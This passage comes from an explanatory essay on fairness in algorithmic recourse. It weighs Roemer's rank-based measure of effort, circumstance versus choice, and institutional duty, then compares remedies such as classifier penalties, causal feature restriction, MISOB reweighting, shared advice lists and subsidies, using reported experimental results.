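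This is little use to Dawn, because other people enjoy the advantages. Von Kügelgen and colleagues similarly argue that it is little consolation to someone who was unfairly rejected that other members of her group were treated better.

But if the successes of other students in her group don't compensate Dawn, their failures don't add to her complaint either. The gap in averages is then best understood as evidence that belonging to her group makes a student's route longer, rather than as a wrong in itself.

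To find out whether group membership puts a given person further from approval, we have to compare her with her counterfactual twin in the other group. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' causal model of the income example, every rejected member of the wider group would have been half as far from approval had she belonged to the other group. If the model is right, each of them has a complaint of her own, even though some rejected members of the narrower group are further from approval than she is.

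### Roemer's measure of effort

In the comparison so far, gaining a point counts as the same effort for Dawn as for Anne. The economist John Roemer developed an influential alternative for comparing the efforts of people from different backgrounds.

Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, divides the causes of a person's success into policy, circumstances and effort. Society holds people responsible only for their effort. People with the same circumstances form a "type". But circumstances also affect how much effort people make. Children at well-funded schools, for instance, tend to stay in education longer. Roemer argues that nobody is responsible for belonging to a type whose members generally make less effort, so he compares each person only with others of the same type. He counts two people as trying equally hard if their efforts rank the same within their types.

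Suppose that effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type, and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. An effort of 1.25 is then at the top of the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. Roemer concludes that a disadvantaged person who made this effort tried very hard, while an advantaged person who made the same effort did not.

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) shows how comparing effort by rank within a group differs from comparing absolute amounts. Suppose an employer counts years of education as effort. Alice has five years and Anna has three, while Bob has five and Ben has seven. Alice has made the same effort as Bob in absolute terms, but the same effort as Ben by rank, because she and Ben each have the most education among the applicants of their own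 sex.

Roemer wants policies that give people of equal rank equal outcomes, as far as possible. If we treat a student's rank on the test as her rank in effort, the gifted programme already does this for acceptance. It admits everyone above the seventieth percentile of either group and rejects both Anne and Dawn, who are at the sixtieth. Demographic parity, combined with choosing the highest scorers in each group, always has this effect.

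Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, extend this idea by using rank to measure the effort of *changing* a feature. They count the percentiles that a person has to climb within her own group. They reason that a level is probably easy for her to reach if most of her group has reached it, and probably hard if very few have. If we apply this measure to the score itself, the comparison between Anne and Dawn changes completely.

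| What each student still has to gain | Anne | Dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 11 | 22 |
| Percentiles of Anne's group | 10 | 21 |
| Percentiles of her own group | 10 | 10 |

Measured by rank within their own groups, the two students have exactly equal recourse, as do any other two students with the same rank. As noted earlier, parity also equalises the groups' average recourse cost on this measure. An institution could therefore accept the argument's other three premises and still deny that it treats anyone unfairly.

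There are good reasons to doubt this defence. Roemer introduced rank to judge how hard people *have* tried. Used that way, it supports Dawn. She and Anne have the same rank, so they have tried equally hard, yet Dawn has twice as many points to gain. If the outcome we care about is how much a student has left to do, rather than whether the programme accepts her, equal effort has led to unequal outcomes. Bell and colleagues cite Roemer's view that we should compare people only with others of the same type, but their own measures fit this use of rank better, because they compare the absolute improvements that the two groups have to make.

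Measuring future effort by rank also assumes that each point is half as hard for Dawn to gain as for Anne, simply because scores in Dawn's group are twice as spread out. An example in Roemer's (2023) *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* suggests why this is suspect. Jack is a white man from an advantaged background and Jill is a black woman from a disadvantaged one. If both are at the sixtieth percentile of income for their type, Roemer says they have made equal efforts, even if Jack studied for many more hours. He adds that this is sensible only if we can explain how Jill's circumstances made it harder for her to study. To justify the assumption about Dawn, we would need to explain how growing up in a poorer family makes points *easier* to gain, when it is usually more plausible that it makes them harder to gain.

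The result also depends on how finely we divide people into types. Roemer acknowledges that if an analyst leaves out a circumstance, its effects count as effort. He calls this a politically conservative assumption, because it makes people seem more responsible for their position than they are. He would include as many circumstances as the data allow, and says that Swedish records are detailed enough for more than a thousand types.

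In the two-cluster population, the cut-off falls between the high-scoring and low-scoring clusters. Suppose everyone in the low clusters went to an underfunded school and everyone in the high clusters went to a good one. If schooling is part of a person's type, there are four types instead of two, and the selector accepts nearly everyone in some types and almost nobody in others. The same decisions now fail Roemer's standard badly, although they satisfied it when there were only two types.

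A person's rank within their own group is therefore a poor measure of future effort, unless people compete only within their own group or we have independent evidence that points are easier to gain in the group with the wider spread.

### Circumstances and choices

Bell and colleagues treat the third premise, that the longer distance comes largely from unchosen circumstances, as a moral starting point rather than a finding. Khan and colleagues describe one way unequal chances can widen the gap between groups. If a bank gives women fewer responsibilities and smaller portfolios than men, the women will have weaker records when a senior job comes up. A fair comparison of records will then favour the men, who will gain still more experience. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering", because a real difference in qualifications hides the original discrimination.

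An institution that defends demographic parity as a matter of justice may already be committed to this premise. Heidari and colleagues (2018) show that parity amounts to equality of opportunity if we assume that everyone equally deserves acceptance. A school that makes this assumption cannot easily say that Dawn deserves a longer route because her score is lower. A school that aims for parity only to pass an audit is not committed to the premise.

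Now suppose Dawn's score is low because she chose not to study, though she could have. A luck egalitarian would normally say that she is responsible for the extra distance.

But Dawn is a schoolchild, and Roemer argues in his 2023 paper that children below some age of consent are not responsible for their choices. If that age is 16, everything a child does before then counts as a circumstance, including how hard she works at school. He accepts that this has radical implications for how much adults owe one another. He also allows for a version in which children gradually become more responsible as they grow up. On either version, Dawn's idleness would not justify her longer route if she were young.

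If Dawn were an adult, her choices would count against her, but they might explain only part of her distance from acceptance. Suppose that by working less she has dropped to the thirtieth percentile of her group, which leaves her 84 points short. Someone at the thirtieth percentile of Anne's group is 42 points short. Dawn's choices can explain why she is further from acceptance than Anne, who is at the sixtieth percentile, but not why she is twice as far away as someone from a better-off family who worked equally little.

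This calculation relies on rank to separate choice from circumstance, and Khan and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate the two. They describe a child born into a circus family who has a talent for acrobatics and practises hard. Her family notices and gives her more training, and she practises even harder. Her success comes from both luck and effort, and the credit cannot be accurately divided between them. They see nothing wrong with this in itself, but think unfairness becomes clear when circumstances help or hinder people in almost every field. By that standard, a low score for one programme gives a person weaker grounds for complaint than a low credit score, which can affect her housing and job as well as her loans.

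Some egalitarians would go further and deny that choice justifies large inequalities. Boston Review's *Equality Matters* (2023) raises the objection that equality of opportunity, when it rests on choice, lets people's lives turn out very differently. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument lends some support to a similar view, because people who have made bad choices need a way to recover as much as anyone else does. An adult Dawn who wasted her chances would still have a claim to some feasible route, but a weaker claim to one as short as Anne's.

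### What the institution owes

Even if Dawn's circumstances are unjust, the programme did not create them. The objection is stronger for a bank, because an applicant further from the cut-off may really be a greater risk. Khan and colleagues point out that a bank has to lend to people who *will* repay, and cannot survive by lending to those who would have repaid with better luck. A loan that a borrower cannot repay may also harm her. Roemer acknowledges a related limit in his own theory of equality of opportunity, which concerns fairness between people who compete for positions and leaves out those who depend on how well the winners perform. In lending, those left out include the bank's depositors.

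Gupta and colleagues reject the idea that equalising recourse "lowers the bar for the disadvantaged". They reply that this assumes the bar was in the right place, when the bar may be evidence of disadvantage.

Whether this reply works depends on how accurate the score is. Khan and colleagues give the example of the SAT, an American college entrance test. Its scores overstate the potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and understate the potential of those who can't. This violates even formal equality of opportunity, which requires an institution to measure relevant qualifications equally well in every group. If the gifted programme's test has the same fault, Dawn can object without relying on any theory about luck.

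The earlier lending example has a similar fault. On raw scores, the rejected minority applicants were further from the cut-off than the rejected majority applicants. A difference in risk cannot justify that gap, because the rejected minority applicants were more creditworthy on average.

In the income example, by contrast, the approval threshold is correct because the company approves exactly the people it should. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that changing the classifier would make recourse perfectly fair there only if it approved everyone or no one. They observe that changing a classifier makes the institution pay for the remedy, and that society could instead change the conditions that produced the gap, for instance through subsidies.

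How much an institution owes also depends on what it is for. Khan and colleagues place decisions on a spectrum between rewarding the qualifications people already have and giving them opportunities to develop new ones. They put loans near the first end, because a bank's main concern is whether an applicant will repay. University admissions belong nearer the other end, because a university exists partly to develop people's abilities and should consider potential as well as past achievement. A school's gifted programme has a similar purpose, so Dawn has a stronger claim on her school than Ruth has on her bank.

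Some critics would rather leave recourse out of the discussion. They argue that people with secure incomes and housing would have less need to reverse decisions, and that recourse gives disadvantaged people another task when they have the least time and money for it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano take this worry seriously, but they think we can reduce insecurity and improve recourse at the same time. They also point out that privileged people already have more recourse, so ignoring it would leave that advantage in place. For example, a wealthy person can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled, and a powerful one can get a child into a prestigious university on a sham athletic scholarship.

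### Unfair classifiers, unfair societies and harmless differences

The same gap in recourse can therefore justify different verdicts, depending on its cause.

| Why one group has further to go | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The score measures one group less accurately | Noisier credit scores for minority applicants | Unfair by the classifier |
| The score penalises something irrelevant | A bankruptcy deduction that does not help to predict default | Unfair by the classifier |
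| The score accurately reflects unequal chances | The income example, if the lower incomes come from worse schooling | Unfair by society |
| Adults with similar chances chose differently | Applicants who borrowed heavily for luxuries | Unequal but not unfair |
| Each point takes the group with further to go less effort | Twice the debt to repay, but twice the spare income | Unequal in points but not in effort |

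To test the first verdict, we can ask whether the gap would shrink if the institution judged people more accurately. If it would, the institution's only good reason to keep the gap is the expense of collecting better information. If the gap would remain even with a perfectly accurate classifier, we have to look at how the groups came to differ.

Real cases can have several causes. Blattner and Nelson traced much of the inaccuracy in minority applicants' credit scores to thin credit files, which a better algorithm cannot fix. Those files may be thin partly because lenders turned the same people away in the past. A lender today could reduce the problem by considering other evidence, such as rent payments, but that lender did not cause all of it.

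Most of the possible explanations give Dawn a complaint against someone. If the test underrates students who cannot afford tutoring, the programme is treating her unfairly. If the test is accurate and her earlier schooling was poor, society is mainly responsible for the unfairness, although her school is part of society and has a duty to help her catch up. Her own choices would weaken her complaint only if she were old enough to be responsible for them, and then only for the part of the distance they explain.

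## Ways to reduce unequal recourse, and what they do to acceptance rates

A bank can retrain its classifier to narrow a gap in recourse, stop using features that group membership affects, or give rejected applicants better advice. A government can change applicants' circumstances, for instance with subsidies. Retraining and dropping features change the bank's decisions immediately, so they can create or break demographic parity, while advice and subsidies don't affect current decisions.

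### A penalty for unequal distance

Gupta and colleagues change how the bank trains its classifier. They start from a support vector machine, which separates acceptances from rejections with a boundary that has as wide a margin as possible on either side. Ordinary training balances the width of the margin against errors on the training data. They add a third term:

minimise ½‖*w*‖² + *ν* × errors + *λ* × *E*, subject to |gap| ≤ *E*

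Here *w* is the list of feature weights, and smaller weights mean a wider margin. The gap is the difference between the two groups in rejected people's mean distance to the boundary. Training chooses both the weights and *E*, a limit on the gap, and *λ* sets how heavily a large *E* is penalized. When *λ* is zero, the result is an ordinary support vector machine.

The gap depends on whom the classifier rejects, which isn't known until training is over. Gupta and colleagues get round this with a loop:

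1. Train an ordinary support vector machine and list the people it rejects.
2. Keep that list fixed, and retrain with the penalty on the gap between those people.
3. List the people whom the new classifier rejects, and go back to step 2.

They ran ten rounds on samples from four data sets, training on 80 percent of each sample and testing on the rest. The credit card samples had 5,000 people each, and the others had 1,000. The table shows how much the average gap shrank.

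| Data | Groups | Linear: training, test | Polynomial: training, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Men and women | 80%, 0% | 91%, 23% |
| Credit cards | Married people and others | 52%, 29% | 51%, 50% |
| Criminal records | Men and women | 84%, 16% | 99%, 23% |
| Give Me Credit | Under 35, and 35 or over | 90%, 9% | 100%, 55% |

Accuracy fell by no more than 1 percent. The linear classifier closed most of the gap for people in its training data, but only 0 to 29 percent of it for new people. The polynomial classifier, whose boundary can curve towards a distant group, closed 23 to 55 percent of the gap for new people. The difference between training and test results was smallest in the largest sample, so more data might help.

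Gupta and colleagues also have a version for classifiers whose workings the bank cannot inspect. It estimates each rejected person's distance from the boundary, then retrains the classifier with less weight on people who are further away. If the nearest rejected person is 5 points short, someone 50 points short gets a tenth of that person's weight. The boundary then tends to move towards the people with low weights. On new people, this reduced the estimated gap by 14 to 100 percent. Accuracy usually fell by at most 2 percent, but sometimes by about 7. Accepted people keep their full weight, so the retrained classifier will probably accept more people overall, but the method doesn't control which group the additional people come from.

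Von Kügelgen and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy when they tested the original method on artificial data. Accuracy fell from 86.5 to 68.1 percent on one data set and by more than 20 points on two similar ones. On three others, where a nonlinear rule determined who was qualified, it fell by less than a point. But the ordinary classifier had almost no gap in distance on those three, so the method had little to correct.

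The benefit in the first case is also smaller than the change in distance makes it look. The gap in average distance fell from 0.96 to 0.04, but the gap in recourse cost fell only from 0.40 to 0.28. No feature influences another in these data, so the two measures should differ only in their units and in small search errors. The distances are in multiples of each classifier's own margin, so a wider margin makes them smaller without bringing anyone closer to acceptance. Recourse cost is therefore the better measure of the benefit.

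The penalty does not ensure demographic parity. Gupta and colleagues give no acceptance rates for their experiments, and Barrainkua and colleagues found a case in which the method gave two groups similar mean costs while rejecting far more of one group. As shown earlier, equalizing the groups' average shortfalls can even require unequal acceptance rates. The penalty also lowers accuracy, which hurts the bank and any creditworthy applicants whom the less accurate classifier turns down. The training method for equal improvability makes a similar trade-off, but it uses an effort budget instead of the average shortfall.

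### How the penalty can reward worse features

In step 2 of the loop, the list of rejected people is fixed, so with a linear classifier, a group's mean distance from the boundary equals the distance of its average profile. The two means are equal only if the weights give both average profiles the same score. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because it changes both distances by the same amount.

Suppose a bank scores people on their savings and their years in their current job. The rejected men have, on average, $3,000 more in savings than the rejected women and one more year in the job. If the bank gives *p* points for each $1,000 and *q* points for each year, the groups are equally far from acceptance only if

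3*p* + *q* = 0

A bank that gives 1 point for each $1,000 would have to deduct 3 points for each year in the job. If the rejected women had the extra year instead, the condition would be 3*p* − *q* = 0, and the bank could meet it by giving 3 points for each year. So a linear classifier can equalise distance sensibly when each group is ahead on at least one feature, but if one group is behind on every feature, it can do so only by rewarding people for making some feature worse.

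Bell and colleagues set up their simulation in the second way, with the disadvantaged group's low-scoring cluster behind on both features. This may explain how the boundary began to rotate in the run mentioned earlier. At the start, a rejected person had to raise her first feature to get a place, but by the fifteenth step she had to lower both features. The algebra accounts for only one weight changing sign. The other may have changed because the model was repeatedly retrained on people who had already responded to earlier boundaries.

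An auditor looking only at waiting times could easily have missed this problem. When the groups made equal effort and started furthest apart, the remedy changed the disadvantaged group's wait from 1.57 steps longer than the other group's to 0.40 steps shorter. The problem was visible in the effort ratios, since two of the twelve that Bell and colleagues report for this method were negative, presumably because some successful applicants had lowered their scores.

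A bank can prevent the inversion by requiring each weight to have a sensible sign, so that more savings can never lower a score. But when one group is behind on every feature, a linear classifier with sensible signs cannot equalise the distances in step 2. It gets closest by relying on the feature that least separates the rejected groups, even if that feature predicts repayment poorly.

### Inputs that group membership does not affect

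A different approach is to remove the group's influence before training. Proposition 3.6 in von Kügelgen and colleagues' paper shows that if a classifier uses only features that group membership does not influence, directly or through other features, each person has the same recourse cost as her twin, provided both can take the same actions at the same cost. This is because the twins start with the same score and still match after any given action.

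To apply this, an analyst needs to know which features influence which, but not by how much. The drawback is that group membership often influences many features. In the causal graph that von Kügelgen and colleagues use for the Adult data, sex, age and nationality all affect education and marital status, so a classifier could not use either of those features or anything they influence.

The lender can recover some of the lost information by using background factors. In the earlier savings example, the background factor is the part of the balance that salary and group don't explain. The applicant has $25,000 in savings and his twin has $10,000, but both have a background factor of $2,500, so a lender that replaced the balance with this factor would treat them alike. To calculate it, the lender needs the equations as well as the graph, and it cannot fully test the assumptions behind them.

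Von Kügelgen and colleagues tried both approaches on their artificial data. Accuracy was as follows, in percent.

| How features and labels arise | All features | Unaffected features only | With background factors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence between features, linear labels | 86.5 | 65.5 | 86.5 |
| Linear influence, linear labels | 89.5 | 67.4 | 89.6 |
| Nonlinear influence, linear labels | 88.2 | 65.9 | 88.0 |
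| No influence between features, nonlinear labels | 90.8 | 66.7 | 90.7 |
| Linear influence, nonlinear labels | 91.1 | 58.4 | 91.1 |
| Nonlinear influence, nonlinear labels | 90.6 | 62.0 | 90.1 |

Both approaches gave every person the same recourse cost as her twin, and no other method did. Using only the unaffected features lowered accuracy by 21 to 33 points. Adding background factors seems to lower accuracy very little, but von Kügelgen and colleagues used the true factors, which a real lender could only estimate. They describe these accuracies as an upper bound.

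The 86.5 percent accuracy in the first row looks too high, even as an upper bound. The causal model assumes that no hidden factor influences both a person's group and her features, so inputs that group membership doesn't affect are statistically independent of it. A classifier that uses only those inputs must therefore accept the same share of each group. But in the equations behind the first row, about 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other are qualified. If the classifier accepts half of each group, it must be wrong about at least 20 percent of people, and no other shared acceptance rate does better. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 80 percent, and with these particular inputs the limit is about 78 percent.

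The reported gap in mean recourse cost supports the same conclusion. It should be close to zero, but it was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary classifier. The most likely explanation is that the inputs in the experiment still carried some information about group membership.

If the causal model is right, this remedy does more for demographic parity than any of the others. It gives the groups the same distribution of scores, so their acceptance rates and mean shortfalls match at every cut-off. The bank's predictions become less accurate, by an amount that depends on how much the groups actually differ in the outcome it wants to predict.

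Using background factors as inputs may also leave rejected applicants worse off. In the simulation, people cannot change these factors, so they can act on only one of the three features. If an applicant made an effort to save more, it would not help her application. A lender could recalculate the factor from her new balance, but would then have to decide whether the change in savings came from her own effort or from her group's circumstances.

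### Giving more weight to costly mistakes

Barrainkua and colleagues concentrate on qualified people whom the classifier rejects. Their method, MISOB (from "minimax social burden"), works as follows.

1. Train the classifier normally for a short time.
2. Find the recourse cost of each qualified person whom it rejects. Everyone else has a burden of zero.
3. Give each person the weight 1 + *α* × *N* × (her burden / total burden), where *N* is the number of people.
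4. Retrain, counting each person's error in proportion to her weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose there are 100 people, *α* is 0.3, and the classifier has wrongly rejected three people with recourse costs of 1, 2 and 7. Their weights become 4, 7 and 22, while the other 97 people keep a weight of 1. The third person's large weight strongly pushes the next classifier towards accepting her, or at least rejecting her by a smaller margin.

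The method doesn't use group membership, so a bank can train one classifier and then check the results for any group, including combinations such as women of a particular race. Despite its name, the method gives weight to individuals with high burdens rather than directly minimising the worst-off group's burden, so it helps that group only if enough of those individuals belong to it.

Barrainkua and colleagues trained a neural network on ten random splits of the Adult data. They compared MISOB with a method from Hardt and colleagues that flips some decisions at random to achieve equal opportunity, meaning that both groups have the same true positive rate (the share of qualified people, here those earning over $50,000, who are accepted). The results below are for men and women. They computed recourse costs with Growing Spheres, which samples random profiles from a widening region around a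 person until it finds one the model accepts.

| | Ordinary training | Equalised true positive rates | MISOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Social burden, worse-off sex | 4.73 | 24.46 | 2.59 |
| Gap in social burden | 0.54 | 13.98 | 0.33 |
| Lower true positive rate | 32% | 0% | 55% |
| Lower acceptance rate | 6% | 0% | 10% |
| Gap in acceptance rates | 7 points | 0 points | 16 points |

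MISOB reduced the worse-off sex's burden by 45 percent. With two other ways of finding recourse, the burden fell by 39 and 35 percent, but the gap between the sexes grew.

The comparison with equalised true positive rates is much weaker evidence. That classifier accepted almost nobody of either sex, so we can infer little from its burden of 24.46 about what happens when a working classifier treats qualified men and women equally. The burden also varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 25.08.

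The ordinary network accepted only about 6 percent of one sex and 13 percent of the other, and it rejected most of the qualified people in both groups. MISOB raised the acceptance rates to about 10 and 26 percent. Some of MISOB's benefit may come from accepting more people, which a bank could do without retraining by lowering the ordinary network's cut-off. A better comparison would be between MISOB and an ordinary network with a lower cut-off, but Barrainkua and colleagues do not report one.

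The pattern was similar on two other data sets, but the evidence is weak. On the German credit data, with the same network and search method, the worse-off age group's burden fell from 30.92 to 13.78, but the standard deviations were 61.27 and 39.10. On Give Me Credit, the burden fell from 3.27 to 1.65, but the classifier was right 56 percent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

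Demographic parity was already absent on the Adult data, and the gap in acceptance rates more than doubled, with the ratio of the rates falling from about 0.46 to 0.38. We should expect this when more members of one group are qualified, because a classifier that recognises more qualified people will accept more from that group. A bank that also wanted parity would need a further step, such as selection within each group or preferential resampling, which did most to equalise acceptance rates in Cavus and Yardimci's comparison.

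The bank loses little accuracy if *α* is moderate, since accuracy held steady at *α* = 0.3 but can fall when *α* is above 0.5. The harder requirement is knowing which rejected people were qualified, which step 2 depends on. MISOB would change nothing in the income example, where the company rejects no qualified people and every burden is already zero.

### Helping the worst-off group or closing the gap

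The equalised classifier in the last table had no gap in acceptance rates or true positive rates because it rejected nearly everyone. Philosophers call it levelling down when a change makes the better-off worse off and benefits nobody, as in the earlier example where Ruth's bank deducts 30 points from every rejected man's score.

Barrainkua and colleagues argue that a bank should therefore aim first to reduce the burden of the worst-off group. They call this a Rawlsian approach, after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. Their case is strongest for social burden, because its ideal value is zero for everyone. A qualified woman whom the bank wrongly rejects gains nothing if the bank starts treating qualified men just as badly. Making a loan or public service harder to get also harms people who need it.

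But when people compete for a limited number of places, an improvement for one group can leave another worse off. Suppose a new classifier reduces the burden of qualified women from 4 to 3.5 and that of qualified men from 3 to 0.5. If a bank lends to everyone above a fixed cut-off, both groups are better off. If it has a fixed number of loans, many more men will now reach the cut-off, which will rise, and the women may end up further from it than before. In that case, the gap between the two groups' burdens is a sign that the women's burden may increase.

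The gap may also matter in itself, as Gupta and colleagues' worry about token recourse suggests. A classifier could pass a test based only on the worst-off by slightly improving one group's poor recourse, even while giving the other group easy recourse.

A sensible compromise is to rule out any change that increases the worst-off group's burden, then prefer the classifier with the smallest gap between groups among those that leave that group about equally well off. A bank that can make only a limited number of loans should measure the burden again after applicants have responded.

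### Advice that works equally well for both groups

*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a remedy that leaves the classifier unchanged. In its example, a lender rejects two people with similar finances. One learns that a $10,000 raise would be enough, while the other learns that she should find a co-signer and improve her credit score. If such differences depend on group membership, the advice itself is unfair.

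Their system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It builds a shared list of up to five actions, changing one feature of one action at a time. In one version, the reward is

average success rate + number of useful actions − difference in success rates − average distance

where a group's success rate is the share of its rejected members for whom at least one action works. The search aims for a difference of at most 10 percentage points. Another version gives both groups the same number of actions that each work for more than 60 percent of people, and a third combines the two aims. Ezzeddine and colleagues report that on three data sets the method achieved fairness for individuals and groups while keeping the recommended changes realistic and reasonably small.

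Levelling down can increase the reward, however. Suppose one list works for 80 percent of rejected men and 60 percent of rejected women. With the equal weights that Ezzeddine and colleagues use, the average success rate minus the difference between the groups contributes 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 to the reward. A second list that works for 62 percent of men and 60 percent of women contributes 0.61 − 0.02 = 0.59. If the lists are otherwise alike, the second scores higher, although it helps fewer men and no more women. A minimum target for the average success rate limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

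Gupta and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the decision boundary has to move. If the classifier itself puts one group further from acceptance, advice can equalise the effort required of each group only by steering some people away from their easiest option, which they are still free to find and take.

Better advice is the right remedy when the advice caused the gap, as it did with the What-If method in Cavus and Yardimci's comparison. It would not help in the income example, because the advice there, to earn enough to reach the average, cannot be improved.

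No decision changes, so demographic parity holds or fails as before. Ezzeddine and colleagues require the classifier to be fair first, so that fair-looking advice cannot hide unfair decisions.

### Subsidies

In the income example, no useful change to the classifier would make recourse equal, so von Kügelgen and colleagues consider changing people's incomes. In their model, society pays a subsidy of 1.5 units to every member of the wide group whose income is more than 1.5 units below average. The subsidy is too small to lift any recipient over the cut-off, so the company still approves the same people, exactly half of each group.

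About 23 percent of the wide group qualifies for the subsidy, or 45 percent of its rejected members. The subsidy lowers the mean shortfall among the group's rejected members by 1.5 × 0.453 = 0.68, from 1.60 to 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the narrow group. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the result as equal effort for the two groups, but about 15 percent of the original gap remains.

No other subsidy of this form would close the gap. Paying 1 unit to everyone more than 1 unit below average leaves a mean shortfall of 0.98, and paying 2 units to everyone more than 2 below leaves 0.96. A lower threshold allows larger payments but reaches fewer people. Von Kügelgen and colleagues chose the threshold that narrows the gap most, which is also the most expensive. Each recipient remains rejected, so every unit of subsidy removes exactly one unit of shortfall at any threshold.

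A sharp threshold also treats people with nearly equal shortfalls very differently. Someone 1.51 units below average receives the subsidy and ends up 0.01 short, while someone 1.49 below receives nothing and stays 1.49 short. Society could avoid this by paying each rejected member of the wide group half of her shortfall. The group's shortfalls would then match the narrow group's at every percentile, with a mean of 0.80, but this would cost about 17 percent more than the threshold scheme.

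Both schemes work only if people keep the money as their own incomes rise. If a woman 2 units short receives 1 unit, she needs to earn 1 more. But if the subsidy shrinks as she earns more and disappears when she reaches the average, she still has to earn the full 2.

The subsidy also affects later acceptance rates. Suppose that everyone within half a unit of the cut-off manages to reach it before applying again.

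| Share approved | Narrow group | Wide group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First application | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Second application, no subsidy | 69% | 60% | 0.87 |
| Second application, threshold subsidy | 69% | 67% | 0.96 |

Without the subsidy, unequal recourse turns into unequal acceptance as soon as people act. With it, most of the parity survives.

Taxpayers pay for this remedy, not the bank. If the budget is too small for everyone, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest choosing recipients at random. In this example, giving the money to half of those eligible would leave a mean shortfall of 1.26. In more complicated cases, a government could give priority to people whose recourse costs most exceed their twins'. Subsidies suit cases where the score is accurate and society made the groups unequal. If the score underrates one group, taxpayers would be paying for the bank's mistake.

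### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect on recourse | Who pays | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for unequal distance | Gap for new people falls by 0–29% (linear) or 23–55% (polynomial) | The bank and the people it misjudges; accuracy losses range from almost nothing to over 20 points | Unprotected, and full success may require breaking it |
| Only features that group does not affect | Equal for each person and her twin, if they can take the same actions at the same cost | The bank, with accuracy losses of 21–33 points on artificial data | Holds at every cut-off, if the causal model is right |
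| Background factors added | The same guarantee, but fewer features to act on | The bank, whose loss depends on how far the groups differ, and applicants with fewer options | Holds at every cut-off, if the causal model is right |
| MISOB | Worse-off sex's social burden falls by 35–45% on the Adult data | Little accuracy loss at moderate settings, but the bank must know who was qualified | Unprotected; the acceptance gap grew from 7 to 16 points |
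| Shared list of actions | Advice succeeds about equally often; distances stay the same | Anyone steered away from a cheaper option | Unchanged until people act |
| Threshold subsidy | Mean shortfall falls from 1.60 to 0.92, against 0.80 in the other group | Taxpayers | Unchanged at first, and better preserved once people act |
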